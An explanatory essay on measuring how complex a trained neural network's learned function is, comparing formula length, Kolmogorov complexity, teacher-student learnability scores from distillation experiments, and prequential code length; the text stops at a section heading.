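# Measuring the complexity of what a neural network has learned by how easily it can be learned again

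## What is being measured, and why not write the rule down?

An artificial neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, an algorithm feeds it examples, computes how far its outputs are from the desired ones (the loss), and changes the weights slightly to reduce that gap. After many rounds, the network computes a rule that maps any input to an output, such as a photograph to the word "cat". Nobody wrote that rule down, and usually nobody can read it off the weights, but we can still ask how complicated it is.

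There are two broad ways to measure the complexity of a learned rule. The older one is to write the rule as briefly as possible in some language and count the symbols. The other is to give a fresh learner examples of the rule and record how quickly it learns. The second is appealing largely because the symbol count in the first depends on the choice of language, and this dependence is strong for small rules.

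### The rule, as opposed to the weights, the data or the architecture

People call several different things complex when they talk about a network, and a small example can show all of them. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take seven yes/no inputs and give one yes/no output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so everything such a network does fits in a table of 128 lines. There are 2^128 possible tables, or about 3 × 10^38. Their network had ten layers of forty units each, with well over ten thousand weights, and could represent every one of these tables.

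The weights are a poor guide to how complex the rule is. The network that outputs "no" for every input has as many weights as the network that computes the most irregular table. Many settings of the weights also compute the same table. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with their connections doesn't change the outputs.

The training data is another separate object. Mingard and colleagues trained on 64 of the 128 lines. Because 2^64 different tables agree with any such set of labels, the data alone doesn't determine which table the network ends up computing. Data can also have its own complexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from a dataset.

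An architecture's hypothesis space is the set of all functions it can represent. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that bounds how badly a trained model can do on new inputs, has traditionally measured the size or richness of this set, known as capacity. Capacity is a property of the architecture, so it is the same for the network that always answers "no" and the irregular network with the same architecture.

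The score applies to the learned behaviour of one particular trained network, which is the function, or table, from inputs to outputs that the network computes.

### One rule, several lengths

The usual measure of a function's complexity is its description length, the number of symbols in the shortest statement of it. For example, we could sort objects by the rule "both square and red" or the rule "exactly one of square and red", writing p for "square" and q for "red". Writing these rules in symbols also requires operators. AND, OR and NOT have their everyday meanings. NAND is true unless both its parts are true, NOR is true when neither part is true, and XOR is true when exactly one part is true.

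In a language that has XOR, the second rule is XOR(p, q): three symbols, if each operator and each property counts as one. In a language whose only operator is NAND, the shortest version is NAND(NAND(p, NAND(p, q)), NAND(q, NAND(p, p))), which takes eleven. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, list the shortest formulas for every two-property rule in three such languages. Counting symbols in their formulas for the two rules gives this:

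| Rule | NAND only | NOT, AND, OR, NOR | NOT, OR, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both p and q | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Exactly one of p and q | 11 | 7 | 3 |

The order of the numbers changes from column to column, which is a more serious problem than if they all changed by the same factor. "Both" is the simpler rule in the first two languages, but in the last it is twice as long as "exactly one". Which rule is simpler therefore depends on the choice of operators, and nothing about squares or redness gives us a reason to prefer one set of operators over another.

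The effect gets larger with more properties. Four yes/no properties distinguish 16 kinds of object, and since a rule may include or exclude each kind, there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules. This is few enough to find the shortest formula for each one. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports the count, adapted from a 2023 article by Carcassi and Szymanik. A language with nine operators, including AND, OR, NOT, XOR and if-then, can express any of the rules in at most eight symbols. The maximum is sixteen with NAND alone and thirty-five with only OR and NOT.

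These maxima are uncertain. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call the units of length symbols in one place and operators in another. The 2022 paper by Carcassi and Szymanik also gives a different maximum for NAND-only formulas, 26, so either the two papers count length differently or one of the figures is wrong. The maximum length differs greatly between languages whichever figure is used.

One reply is that the choice of language could be an empirical matter. Many cognitive scientists suppose that people think in something like a logical language, a "language of thought", and that a category is easier to learn the shorter its formula in that language. If so, one could infer the language's operators from which categories people learn easily. Carcassi and Szymanik tested in simulation whether this would work even under ideal conditions, and Szymanik's lecture slides, *Abstracting (in) the Language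 of Thought*, describe the procedure. The simulations used 358 languages that can each express all 65,536 categories but assign them different formula lengths. In each experiment, one of these is the true language, and simulated participants give higher prior probability to categories with shorter formulas in it. They see a few objects from a category and then judge the remaining ones. A simulated experimenter, who knows everything about the set-up except the true language, uses those judgements to compute the probability of each language. The runs varied the number of examples (1 to 15), the number of participants (1 to 250) and the strength of the preference for short formulas, giving 25,776 simulated experiments. In a further 1,432, participants judged all sixteen objects one after another and got feedback on each.

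Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik put the success rate at well under one percent of the simulated experiments, and say that recovery works only where the language has few operators, the preference for short formulas is strong and the design is favourable. In the slides, however, Szymanik reports that most of the true languages were recovered under the feedback design with a strong preference for short formulas, and the title of the 2023 article states that the language is recoverable. Part of the gap may come from the denominator, since two hundred successes among some 26,000 simulations would still be under one percent. The two accounts agree on the conditions under which recovery succeeds. An experimenter can't set how strongly real participants prefer short formulas, or how many operators they think with, so it seems fair to treat recovery as the exception.

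### A language to end all languages?

Algorithmic information theory, the field where the theory of computation meets the theory of information, has a well-known answer to this dependence on language. Instead of a small logical language, use a full programming language, in which one can define any operator one is missing. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each arrived at the idea independently between 1964 and 1966, as Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, recounts. Fix a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program whatever. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

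$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

We can write a rule on four properties as a string using its truth table. We list the sixteen kinds of object in some order, then write 1 for each kind the rule includes and 0 for each kind it leaves out.

The definition still mentions U, and the invariance theorem limits how much that matters. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant C such that, for every string x,

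$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le C$$

To prove this, let p be the shortest program for x on V. Because U is universal, we can write an interpreter for V that runs on U, much as we can write a LISP interpreter in Python. The interpreter followed by p is then a program for x on U, and its length is the length of p plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument with U and V swapped gives the other direction, so C can be the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on x, so C doesn't either.

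This is enough for very long strings, because an interpreter of a few thousand bits is negligible when x takes a billion bits to describe. It helps very little with short strings, because nothing keeps C small. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov himself expected reasonable machines to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. But the truth table of a rule on four properties has only sixteen bits. A program can always contain the table verbatim and print it, so no such rule has a complexity above sixteen bits plus a fixed wrapper, and a disagreement of hundreds of bits between machines could exceed the whole range of complexities. The ranking of two rules is safe from a change of machine only if their complexities differ by more than 2C, since each may shift by up to C. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which develops a small programming language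 for describing short sequences, gives the extreme case that for any sequence, some machine assigns that sequence the lowest possible complexity.

Carcassi and Szymanik concede that four properties may be too few for the theorem to help. But using many more is impractical, because the computation needed to find the shortest formulas grows exponentially with the number of properties. They also think the small cases are more relevant to human cognition, because people can hardly be using shortest formulas for categories that depend on dozens of properties.

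Another obstacle for large functions is that K is uncomputable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity. Researchers instead use a compressor, most often one from the Lempel-Ziv family, which scans a string for stretches that have occurred before and counts the new pieces it needs. Repetitive strings therefore score lower than patternless ones. Mingard and colleagues score their seven-input functions this way, using the string of 128 output bits.

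The compressor needs the outputs as a string, so someone has to choose the order of the inputs. For example, the parity rule on four properties includes an object if it has an odd number of them. With the sixteen inputs in ordinary counting order (0000, 0001, 0010 and so on), its truth table is 0110100110010110. If the inputs with an even number of properties come first, the same rule becomes 0000000011111111, which a compressor that looks for repeats will generally shorten more. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report the same problem for the meanings of words like "most" and "some", whose ranking by complexity can change with how they are written as bits.

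Lempel-Ziv scores can still be useful. Mingard and colleagues say that other complexity measures give similar results in their setting, and the scores may well be good enough for a coarse ranking of 128-bit strings. The method doesn't work on much shorter strings. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) puts the limit at a length of about 100, which rules out using it on the sixteen-bit tables.

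### Letting a learner do the measuring

The alternative is to choose a learner, show it examples of what the rule does, and track how fast its answers on new inputs improve. This requires neither a formula for the rule nor a string. If the learner needs few examples, the rule is simple for that learner.

"Learner" here means everything that determines how examples become a trained network: the architecture, how the weights are initialised, the training algorithm, and the budget of examples and steps. The seven-input networks show why these details matter. Suppose the rule is "answer yes exactly when the third input is yes", and a learner has been given the correct answers for 64 of the 128 inputs. Its hypothesis space contains all 2^64 tables that fit those answers, and these tables disagree about the other 64 inputs in every possible way. For comparison, Mingard and colleagues include a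 learner that picks one of the fitting tables at random. It reproduces the 64 answers it was given but does no better than a coin toss on the unseen inputs.

A real network does better on a rule like this because it learns some of the functions that fit the data far more often than others. This preference is its inductive bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate the bias before training by drawing the weights at random a hundred million times and recording which table the network computes each time. Tables with low Lempel-Ziv complexity come up vastly more often than they would if every table were equally likely.

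They could also weaken this preference without changing the hypothesis space. For one type of network, they did this by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1. The network with the wider weights still favours simple tables, and by their estimate the simplest ones are about 10^25 times as probable as the average table. But the number of tables roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, which outweighs this preference, so a random draw of the weights is very likely to give a complex table. After training on the same 64 answers, the network with the weaker bias makes markedly more errors on simple target rules. Both networks do badly on very complex targets.

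To measure this, we train the learner on 8 of the 128 inputs, then on 16, 32 and 64, and each time record its error on the inputs it has not seen. We plot these errors against the number of examples to get a learning curve. We can also plot error against training steps. The curve for the third-input rule should drop early. The curve for a table filled in by coin tosses stays at fifty percent however many examples the learner gets, because the answers it has seen carry no information about the others. A learnability score summarises the curve in one number, such as how many examples the learner needs to reach 95 percent agreement, or the area under the curve.

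Carcassi and Szymanik did something close to this for all 65,536 categories of four properties. Their networks had four input units, one for each property, two hidden layers of sixteen units, and one output unit giving the network's confidence that an object belongs to the category. They trained 25 networks from scratch on every category, more than 1.6 million networks in total, each for 400 passes through the data. The learning effort for a category was the loss averaged over the whole of training,

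$$\text{effort} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t$$

where L_t is the loss on the t-th batch of examples and T the number of batches. A network that gets the category right early has a low loss for most of the run and so a low average. With only sixteen possible inputs there is little to hold back for a test, so this is the area under a curve of training loss, and it reflects how fast a network fits a category more than how well it fills in missing cases. Across categories the effort tends to rise with formula length, more closely in some languages than in others.

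This procedure does not require anyone to choose between NAND and XOR. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik regard that as its main attraction, and argue that the assumptions built into a general-purpose network are broader and less tailored to the subject than a list of logical operators. But someone still has to choose how to encode the objects, here as one number per property, and the network has an inductive bias that may amount to its own description language. Mingard and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture on the same 64 answers to the same simple rules, and a change in the spread of the initial weights was enough to make those rules easy for one network and much harder for the other.

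## How is a network scored by training another on its answers?

Carcassi and Szymanik could train networks on all 65,536 of their rules because each rule came with a complete truth table. A network that classifies photographs has no such table, because even a tiny colour image has more possible values than anyone could list. But we can run the trained network on any input, so we can use it as a teacher. We record its answers on a set of inputs, train a fresh student network on those answers, and check how often the two agree on inputs the student hasn't seen.

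*Learnability of Learned Neural Networks*, a submission to the 2018 ICLR conference on machine learning, turned this procedure into a score. Let f be the teacher's behaviour, D the input distribution and A the learner. The score is the expected share of unseen inputs on which the student agrees with the teacher after n examples:

$$\text{score}_n(f) = \Pr\Big[A\big((x_1,f(x_1)),\dots,(x_n,f(x_n))\big)(x) = f(x)\Big]$$

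Here x_1 to x_n and x are independent draws from D, and the probability also covers the randomness in training. The formula doesn't include the correct answers, so a teacher that gives the same answer to every image should score close to 100 percent, even if it is useless. A teacher whose ten possible answers follow no pattern should score about 10 percent.

### Three piles of photographs

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". They went as follows:

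1. The teacher trains on 25,000 images, with either their true labels or random ones.
2. The trained teacher labels another 25,000 images, whose true labels play no part.
3. A fresh student trains on this second set with the teacher's answers.
4. Teacher and student both classify the remaining 10,000 images. The score is the percentage on which they give the same answer.

So n is 25,000, and each score is one point on a learning curve, whereas a score in bits is a sum over the whole curve. With 10,000 test images, the standard error from the choice of test images is at most half a percentage point. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty.

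The second set of images matters most for teachers trained on random labels. Such a teacher can memorise its labels, and a student trained on its answers to the same images would then mostly be given the same random labels. On new images, the teacher's answers have to come from whatever rule it learned.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) later compared reusing the teacher's training images with using fresh ones, for teachers trained on true labels. Knowledge distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs, usually to get a smaller or better network. Stanton and colleagues split the training images of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, into two halves and trained the teachers on one. Students trained on the other half agreed with the teacher more often on test images than students trained on the teacher's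 half, but were less accurate. Fresh images are therefore better for measuring a teacher's behaviour.

### What made a teacher easy to learn

VGG11, a deep image network with eleven layers of weights, scored 73.47 percent as a teacher after training on true labels and 17.99 percent after training on random labels. Both teachers have the same architecture, and therefore the same hypothesis space, so a measure of capacity gives them the same value.

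Other teachers were shallow networks that differed in width, the number of filters (small pattern detectors that a layer slides across the image). Wider teachers scored higher at every student width in the experiment. Even a 16-filter student agreed more often with a 1,024-filter teacher than with a 16-filter one. This is surprising if you equate a network's complexity with its number of weights. A wide network can represent very irregular functions, but training apparently doesn't lead it to one here.

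Minibatch size, the number of examples the training algorithm processes before each change to the weights, also affected the score. Teachers trained with larger minibatches scored lower, so the same architecture can end up with behaviour that is easier or harder to learn depending on how we train it.

In all of these results, the teachers that scored well may also be the more accurate ones, so a more learnable teacher isn't necessarily a simpler one. An accurate teacher's answers are mostly the true labels, and networks can learn the true labels of CIFAR-10. The high scores may therefore reflect how learnable the task is and provide little evidence about the rule that a particular network uses.

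### Does the student copy the mistakes?

One way to tell whether a student has learned the teacher's answers or the true labels is to look only at images that the teacher gets wrong. A student that had learned the true labels perfectly would never repeat the teacher's wrong answers. Students reproduced about 47 percent of VGG11's errors and about 67 percent of the widest shallow network's. With ten classes there are nine wrong answers, so a student that picked a wrong answer at random would match about 11 percent of the teacher's errors.

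We can use these figures to work out how much accuracy contributes to the score. Let a be the teacher's accuracy, r the student's rate of agreement where the teacher is right, and e its rate of agreement where the teacher is wrong. Then

$$\text{score} = a\,r + (1-a)\,e$$

For VGG11, the score is 73.47 percent and e, the rate at which the student matches the teacher's wrong answers, is about 47 percent. The score is an average of r and e weighted by the teacher's accuracy, so r, the rate for correct answers, must be above 73.47 percent whatever that accuracy is. The student is therefore at least one and a half times as likely to match a correct answer as a wrong one, which raises the scores of accurate teachers.

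However, the bonus is too small to explain the gap between true and random labels. Suppose the VGG11 teacher is right on 75 percent of the test images, which makes r about 82 percent. If we keep r and e fixed and lower the accuracy by ten percentage points, the score drops by only about 3.5 points. Even a teacher that was never right would score 47 percent. The teacher trained on random labels scored 17.99, so its answers must be much harder to learn than the mistakes of a teacher trained on true labels.

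This arithmetic isn't enough to interpret smaller differences, such as the effect of minibatch size. Large minibatches often make a network slightly less accurate on new images, which alone would lower the score a little.

e is also imperfect evidence that the student learned this teacher's rule, because networks trained on the same kind of photographs tend to make the same mistakes. Many of them will call a blurry cat a dog, so a student could repeat that error without having learned anything specific to its teacher. The 11 percent baseline would be right only if wrong answers were random.

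Stanton and colleagues give an example of how raw agreement can mislead. Three independently trained networks have accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 percent. The first and third can agree on at most 60 percent of inputs: the 55 percent where the first is right, plus at most the 5 percent where the third is wrong. The second and third must agree on at least 70 percent, because both are right on at least that many. The second therefore looks like a better copy of the third than the first does, even though neither was trained to copy it.

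As a remedy, they train a control student in exactly the same way but on the answers of a different, independently trained teacher, and then compare it with the original teacher. Any agreement the control also reaches can't come from learning the original teacher's particular rule. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, control students often agreed with the teacher nearly as well as the students trained on its answers. This undermines the simple reading of the score. For accurate teachers, it seems that most of the agreement comes from the task and only the small gap between student and control comes from the teacher's particular rule.

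### How much agreement comes for free?

Teachers trained on random labels mostly avoid this problem, because their labels are unrelated to the photographs. On average, these teachers will be right about one time in ten, so resemblance to the true labels can't raise their scores much. A control student trained on one such teacher's answers should also agree with another such teacher only at about chance level.

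Chance isn't exactly 10 percent, though, because a teacher may use some classes more than others. Let q_c be the share of inputs that the teacher puts in class c. A student that ignores the image and guesses with the same frequencies agrees with the teacher at a rate of

$$\sum_c q_c^2$$

A student that always names the teacher's most common class agrees with the teacher at a rate of max q_c, and no student that ignores the image can do better. For the widest shallow network trained on random labels, the class frequencies give about 11 percent agreement for independent guessing and 14.6 percent for always naming the most common class. The network's actual score was 46.49 percent.

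A common way to correct for chance is to ask how much of the possible improvement over a baseline b the student achieved:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b}$$

This gives the wide shallow network about 40 percent with the lower baseline and 37 percent with the higher one. With ten classes, neither baseline can be below 10 percent, so the 17.99 percent for VGG11 trained on random labels corrects to at most 9 percent, whatever the class frequencies.

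These may be the most informative numbers in the 2018 experiments, because accuracy can hardly explain them. Both teachers were trained on random labels, yet a student of the wide shallow network matches its answers on nearly half of new images. That network's inductive bias must lead it to classify new images in a fairly orderly way, even when its training labels have no pattern. VGG11's answers were much less predictable to its students.

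The correction can also change a ranking when tasks differ in their number of classes. Stanton and colleagues measured agreement on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with a thousand classes. Some of their teachers were ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of several networks. In the last column, the correction uses the lowest possible baseline for each task, which is 50 percent for two classes and 0.1 percent for a thousand.

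| Task | Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Agreement | Corrected, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 86.5% | 73.0% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 90.8% | 81.6% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |

The film-review teachers are slightly easier to learn when measured by raw agreement, but clearly harder after correcting for chance, because random guessing would match the teacher's answer on half of the film reviews.

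### Is the rule hard, or is the student a poor learner?

A low score might also mean that training went badly. The student may be able to represent the teacher's rule, and have enough examples to identify it, but still end up with weights that don't compute it.

Stanton and colleagues looked for this in self-distillation, where teacher and student have the same architecture. A perfect solution then certainly exists, because the student could have the teacher's own weights. They trained students on the teacher's full list of class probabilities, which carries more information than its top answer. If z_t and z_s are the raw outputs of teacher and student, and σ_j converts raw outputs into a probability for class j, the student minimises

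$$\mathcal{L} = -\tau^2 \sum_j \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{z_t}{\tau}\right)\log \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{z_s}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature τ flattens the probabilities, so that a higher value makes the student pay more attention to the classes the teacher thought unlikely.

In one easy case, a student copied its teacher almost perfectly. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small early neural network, trained on only 200 handwritten digits and about 85 percent accurate. After training on the teacher's answers to up to several hundred thousand more images, a student with the same architecture agreed with the teacher on over 99 percent of test images, including most of those the teacher got wrong.

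It didn't work for ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100. Stanton and colleagues enlarged the student's training set with synthetic images from a generator network, and agreement rose but stayed below 80 percent. They then tried to make the problem easier in several ways, mostly with a five-network ensemble as the teacher. Ordinary flips and crops of the images gave 84.5 percent agreement at τ = 4. Blending pairs of photographs, the best of the other ways of varying the images, gave 86 percent. Doubling the student's depth added two or three points. With VGG networks in place of ResNets, agreement stayed at or below 85 percent.

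This is partly because students often failed to match the teacher even on their own training images. Agreement on the training set was 95 percent with 50,000 synthetic images, but only 60 percent in self-distillation with a combination of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes.

To find out why, they moved to a smaller network, ResNet-20. After 300 passes through the data, agreement on the training images was 78.95 percent, and after 5,000 passes it was 83.3 percent. Another optimiser, Adam, did worse. Then they started the student part of the way towards the solution, with initial weights

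$$\theta_s = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

where θ_t are the teacher's final weights and θ_r are random. Up to λ = 0.25 the student still ended up in a poor solution. At λ = 0.375 it suddenly reached nearly 100 percent. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights, on the other hand, made no difference: test agreement was 77.1 percent, against 77.2 percent from a random start.

Starting near the teacher's final weights gives the student much of the solution, so it doesn't test learning, but it does show that a student with the right capacity and data can miss a solution that exists. The score then depends on where the student starts. One can define the learner to include its initialisation and training algorithm, which makes a failure of optimisation part of what the score measures. Under that definition, the score shows how hard a behaviour is for one learner, but a low score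 isn't enough to conclude that the rule itself is complex.

I don't think poor optimisation can account for all of the disagreement, though.

With ordinary flips and crops, ResNet-56 students matched the teacher almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed with it on 15 percent or more of the test images. That disagreement comes from how the students generalized to images they hadn't seen, which is what a learnability score should capture. It would help to report agreement on the training images next to every score. VGG11's 17.99 percent, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing whether the student fitted its 25,000 training answers.

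In the table of ensembles, students matched the combined behaviour of five networks more closely than that of a single network on both tasks. The same happened on CIFAR-100 with ensembles of up to twelve. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out the probabilities of unlikely classes, which would make the combined behaviour easier to match even though it takes many more weights to produce.

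### The student's errors have a direction

*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) replied to these findings by looking at individual inputs instead of averages. Across more than twenty combinations of architecture and data, students usually exaggerated the teacher's confidence levels, whether high or low. In the image tasks, when the teacher had low confidence in its top answer, the student tended to have even less. In most of the language tasks, when the teacher was confident, the student was even more confident. This also happened in self-distillation, so a lack of capacity can't be the cause. The exceptions were mainly in language tasks where the teacher and student had different architectures.

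Only some of this affects the agreement score. Extra confidence in the teacher's top answer doesn't change which class ranks first, but reduced confidence can let another class rank above it.

They trace the exaggeration to gradient descent, the usual algorithm for adjusting the weights. In linear regression one can work this out exactly. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data are most spread out. If λ measures the spread along one direction (it is no longer the mixing weight from above), then after training for time t the teacher has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the distance to its final value. A student trained for time t on a teacher that stopped at time T has covered

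$$(1-e^{-\lambda t})(1-e^{-\lambda T})$$

If a strong direction has λ = 1, a weak one has λ = 0.1, and both networks train for two units of time each, the student covers 75 percent of the distance along the strong direction and 3 percent along the weak one. When the teacher had covered 75 percent along the strong direction, it had already covered 13 percent along the weak one. The student is therefore biased toward strong directions, as the teacher is, but more strongly.

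The proof covers only linear regression, though Nagarajan and colleagues observed the same pattern in small neural networks. If the pattern holds more widely, a student should disagree with its teacher most where the teacher's behaviour depends on features that gradient descent learns late. The mismatch would then give some information about the teacher's rule, but only about how well it suits gradient descent.

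### Language models

The experiments so far used image classifiers and fairly small text classifiers. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) measured agreement between student and teacher language models. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion weights and came from the Qwen and LLaMA families. The study covered three distillation methods and 19 tasks in mathematics, commonsense reasoning and following instructions. They recorded how often the student's final answer matched the teacher's, and used BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, to compare their written reasoning.

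Distillation helped the smallest Qwen student most, improving it by 10.4 percent in mathematics, compared with 0.2 percent for the 7-billion-weight student. But in the mathematical tasks, Ramesh and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between how well a student performed and how often it agreed with its teacher. Students that did well also didn't always reproduce the teacher's reasoning. So Stanton and colleagues' distinction between a good student and a faithful one also applies to much larger models.

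These figures aren't complexity scores, however. Ramesh and colleagues wanted to know what makes distillation useful, and their students had already trained on a large body of text. Distillation adjusted only a small set of added weights. Two models with this kind of prior training will give many of the same answers even before distillation. To turn their agreement into a learnability score, one would have to subtract their agreement before distillation, then train a control student on another teacher to find out how much of the remaining agreement any competent teacher would have produced.

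## How is ease of learning turned into bits?

A student's agreement with its teacher after a fixed number of examples, such as 25,000 photographs, is a single point on the student's learning curve. If the curves for two teachers cross, which teacher looks easier to learn depends on the number of examples chosen.

Suppose objects have a hundred yes/no properties. One teacher answers yes when the third property is present, but reverses its answer on a tenth of all objects, chosen at random. The other follows a parity rule, answering yes when an odd number of properties from some fixed set are present. The student can quickly detect when a single property predicts the answer, and it can solve for a parity rule once it has enough examples. After fifty examples, it should agree with the first teacher on about 90 percent of new objects and with the parity teacher on about half. After 150 examples,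 it almost certainly has enough independent equations to work out the parity rule, so its agreement with that teacher rises to 100 percent. Its agreement with the first teacher stays near 90 percent because the exceptions are unpredictable.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give an example much like this one and show that curves also cross on real data. They compare representations, the forms in which data can be given to a learner, such as raw pixels or the internal activity of another network. For each representation, they train a small network, called a probe, to identify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. With 60 labelled digits, the best representation was a compressed code from a network trained to reconstruct the images. Its loss on new digits was 0.70, against 0.88 for features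 from a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.54 for raw pixels. With 31,936 digits, the compressed code was the worst, with a loss of 0.13, against 0.05 for the CIFAR-10 features and 0.10 for raw pixels. Whitney and colleagues vary the inputs and keep the labels fixed, while a learnability score does the reverse, but curves can cross in either case.

We can add up the loss along the whole curve instead of singling out one point. With the right kind of loss, the sum is the number of bits it takes to send the teacher's answers to someone who has the same learner.

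### Sending the answers one at a time

A sender has a list of inputs and the teacher's answer to each, while a receiver has only the inputs. They have agreed beforehand on everything about the learner, including its initial weights and the random seeds, so both can run identical copies of it.

Both copies receive the first input and produce the same probabilities for the possible answers. The sender then uses these probabilities to encode the true answer. An efficient code uses fewer bits for likelier messages, and the best length for a message of probability p is −log₂ p bits. An answer with probability one half takes 1 bit, one with probability one eighth takes 3 bits, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. (Fractions of a bit are possible because a good code packs many answers together.) Once the receiver has decoded the answer, both sides train on it in the same way, so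 their networks stay identical. They then move on to the next input.

If p_{i−1} is the network after training on the first i − 1 labels, the whole message has length

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This sum is the prequential code length, where "prequential" is short for "predictive sequential". Each term is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, in bits. Software often uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats; dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. The network predicts each label before training on it, so every term measures its loss on an unseen input. The sum is therefore the area under the learning curve, and it requires no separate test set. It depends somewhat on the order of the examples, but averaging over several orders reduces this effect.

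*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to A. P. Dawid, who published it in 1984 as an approach to statistics in general. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied it to deep networks. Without a model, the 60,000 training labels of MNIST take log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits each, or about 199,000 bits in total. A prequential code needed only 4,100 bits, about 2 percent of that, so most of the labels must have taken almost no bits. The network reached 99.5 percent accuracy on test images.

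In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used code lengths to evaluate probes. A probe's accuracy indicates whether a representation contains, for example, the parts of speech of the words in a sentence. The code length also reflects how much effort it took to reach that accuracy, and Voita and Titov found that it gave more stable results than accuracy alone.

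### Blocks of labels

Retraining the network after every single label would mean training 60,000 networks for MNIST. In practice, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. If the blocks end after t_1, t_2, …, t_K labels, with t_0 = 0 and t_K = n, the network trained on the first t_k labels encodes the whole of the next block:

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\;\sum_{i=t_k+1}^{t_{k+1}} -\log_2 p_{t_k}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

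The network that encodes a block's labels hasn't trained on any of them, so larger blocks usually make the message longer. The loss tends to fall fastest at the start, so large blocks would add the most length there. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses blocks that grow geometrically. It starts with a block of 250 and uses at most 40 blocks for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100.

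The number of bits also depends on how the network trains between blocks. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, train a network from scratch at each boundary until it stops improving. This takes so much computation that they used only small images and networks with two hidden layers. Yang and colleagues continue from the weights of the previous block. In the version that Finzi and colleagues describe, one network makes a single update for each batch of examples. Suppose a few examples are enough to determine a rule, but a network needs many updates to learn it. Learning the rule will add few bits if each network trains until it stops improving, but many if each example allows only one update, so code lengths from different training schemes are not comparable.

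### Two rules that end up equally well learned

Suppose a student network learns two yes/no rules, A and B, from 400 labels each, in four blocks of 100. Before training, it gives yes and no equal probability, so each label in the first block takes 1 bit to encode. By the end, it has learned both rules equally well, and encoding with the final network takes 0.1 bits per label.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
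|---|---|---|
| Labels 1–100, bits per label | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Labels 101–200 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Labels 201–300 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Labels 301–400 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prequential code length, bits | 160 | 260 |
| All 400 labels under the final network, bits | 40 | 40 |
| Regret, bits | 120 | 220 |

The rules would look equally simple if they were scored only on the last block. Their code lengths differ by 100 bits because the student was slower to learn B.

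The last row is the regret, which is the prequential code length minus what the final network would need for the same labels:

$$R = L_{\text{preq}} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_n(y_i \mid x_i)$$

On a plot, the regret is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. If we send another 100 labels at 0.1 bits each, the code lengths rise to 170 and 270 bits, but the regrets stay at 120 and 220. The regret stops growing once the curve is flat, even though any remaining loss still adds to the code length.

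The regret still depends on the size of the blocks. Of rule A's 120 bits, 90 come from the first block, where the network hasn't trained yet. If A's loss falls within the first twenty labels, smaller blocks would give a much lower regret.

A low regret can also mean either that a rule is easy to learn or that the student can't learn it at all. Suppose a third rule, C, assigns labels by coin toss, and the student makes only one pass through the data. Its loss stays at 1 bit per label throughout, so the code length is 400 bits and the regret is zero. A rule that always answers yes would also have a low regret, because the loss drops almost at once. Finzi and colleagues point out the same ambiguity for datasets, but it suits their purpose, because they want to measure learnable structure and random data has none. When the regret is used to score a teacher, it should be reported with the final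 loss, because otherwise a teacher whose answers the student can't learn will look simple.

### Choosing a tolerance instead of a sample size

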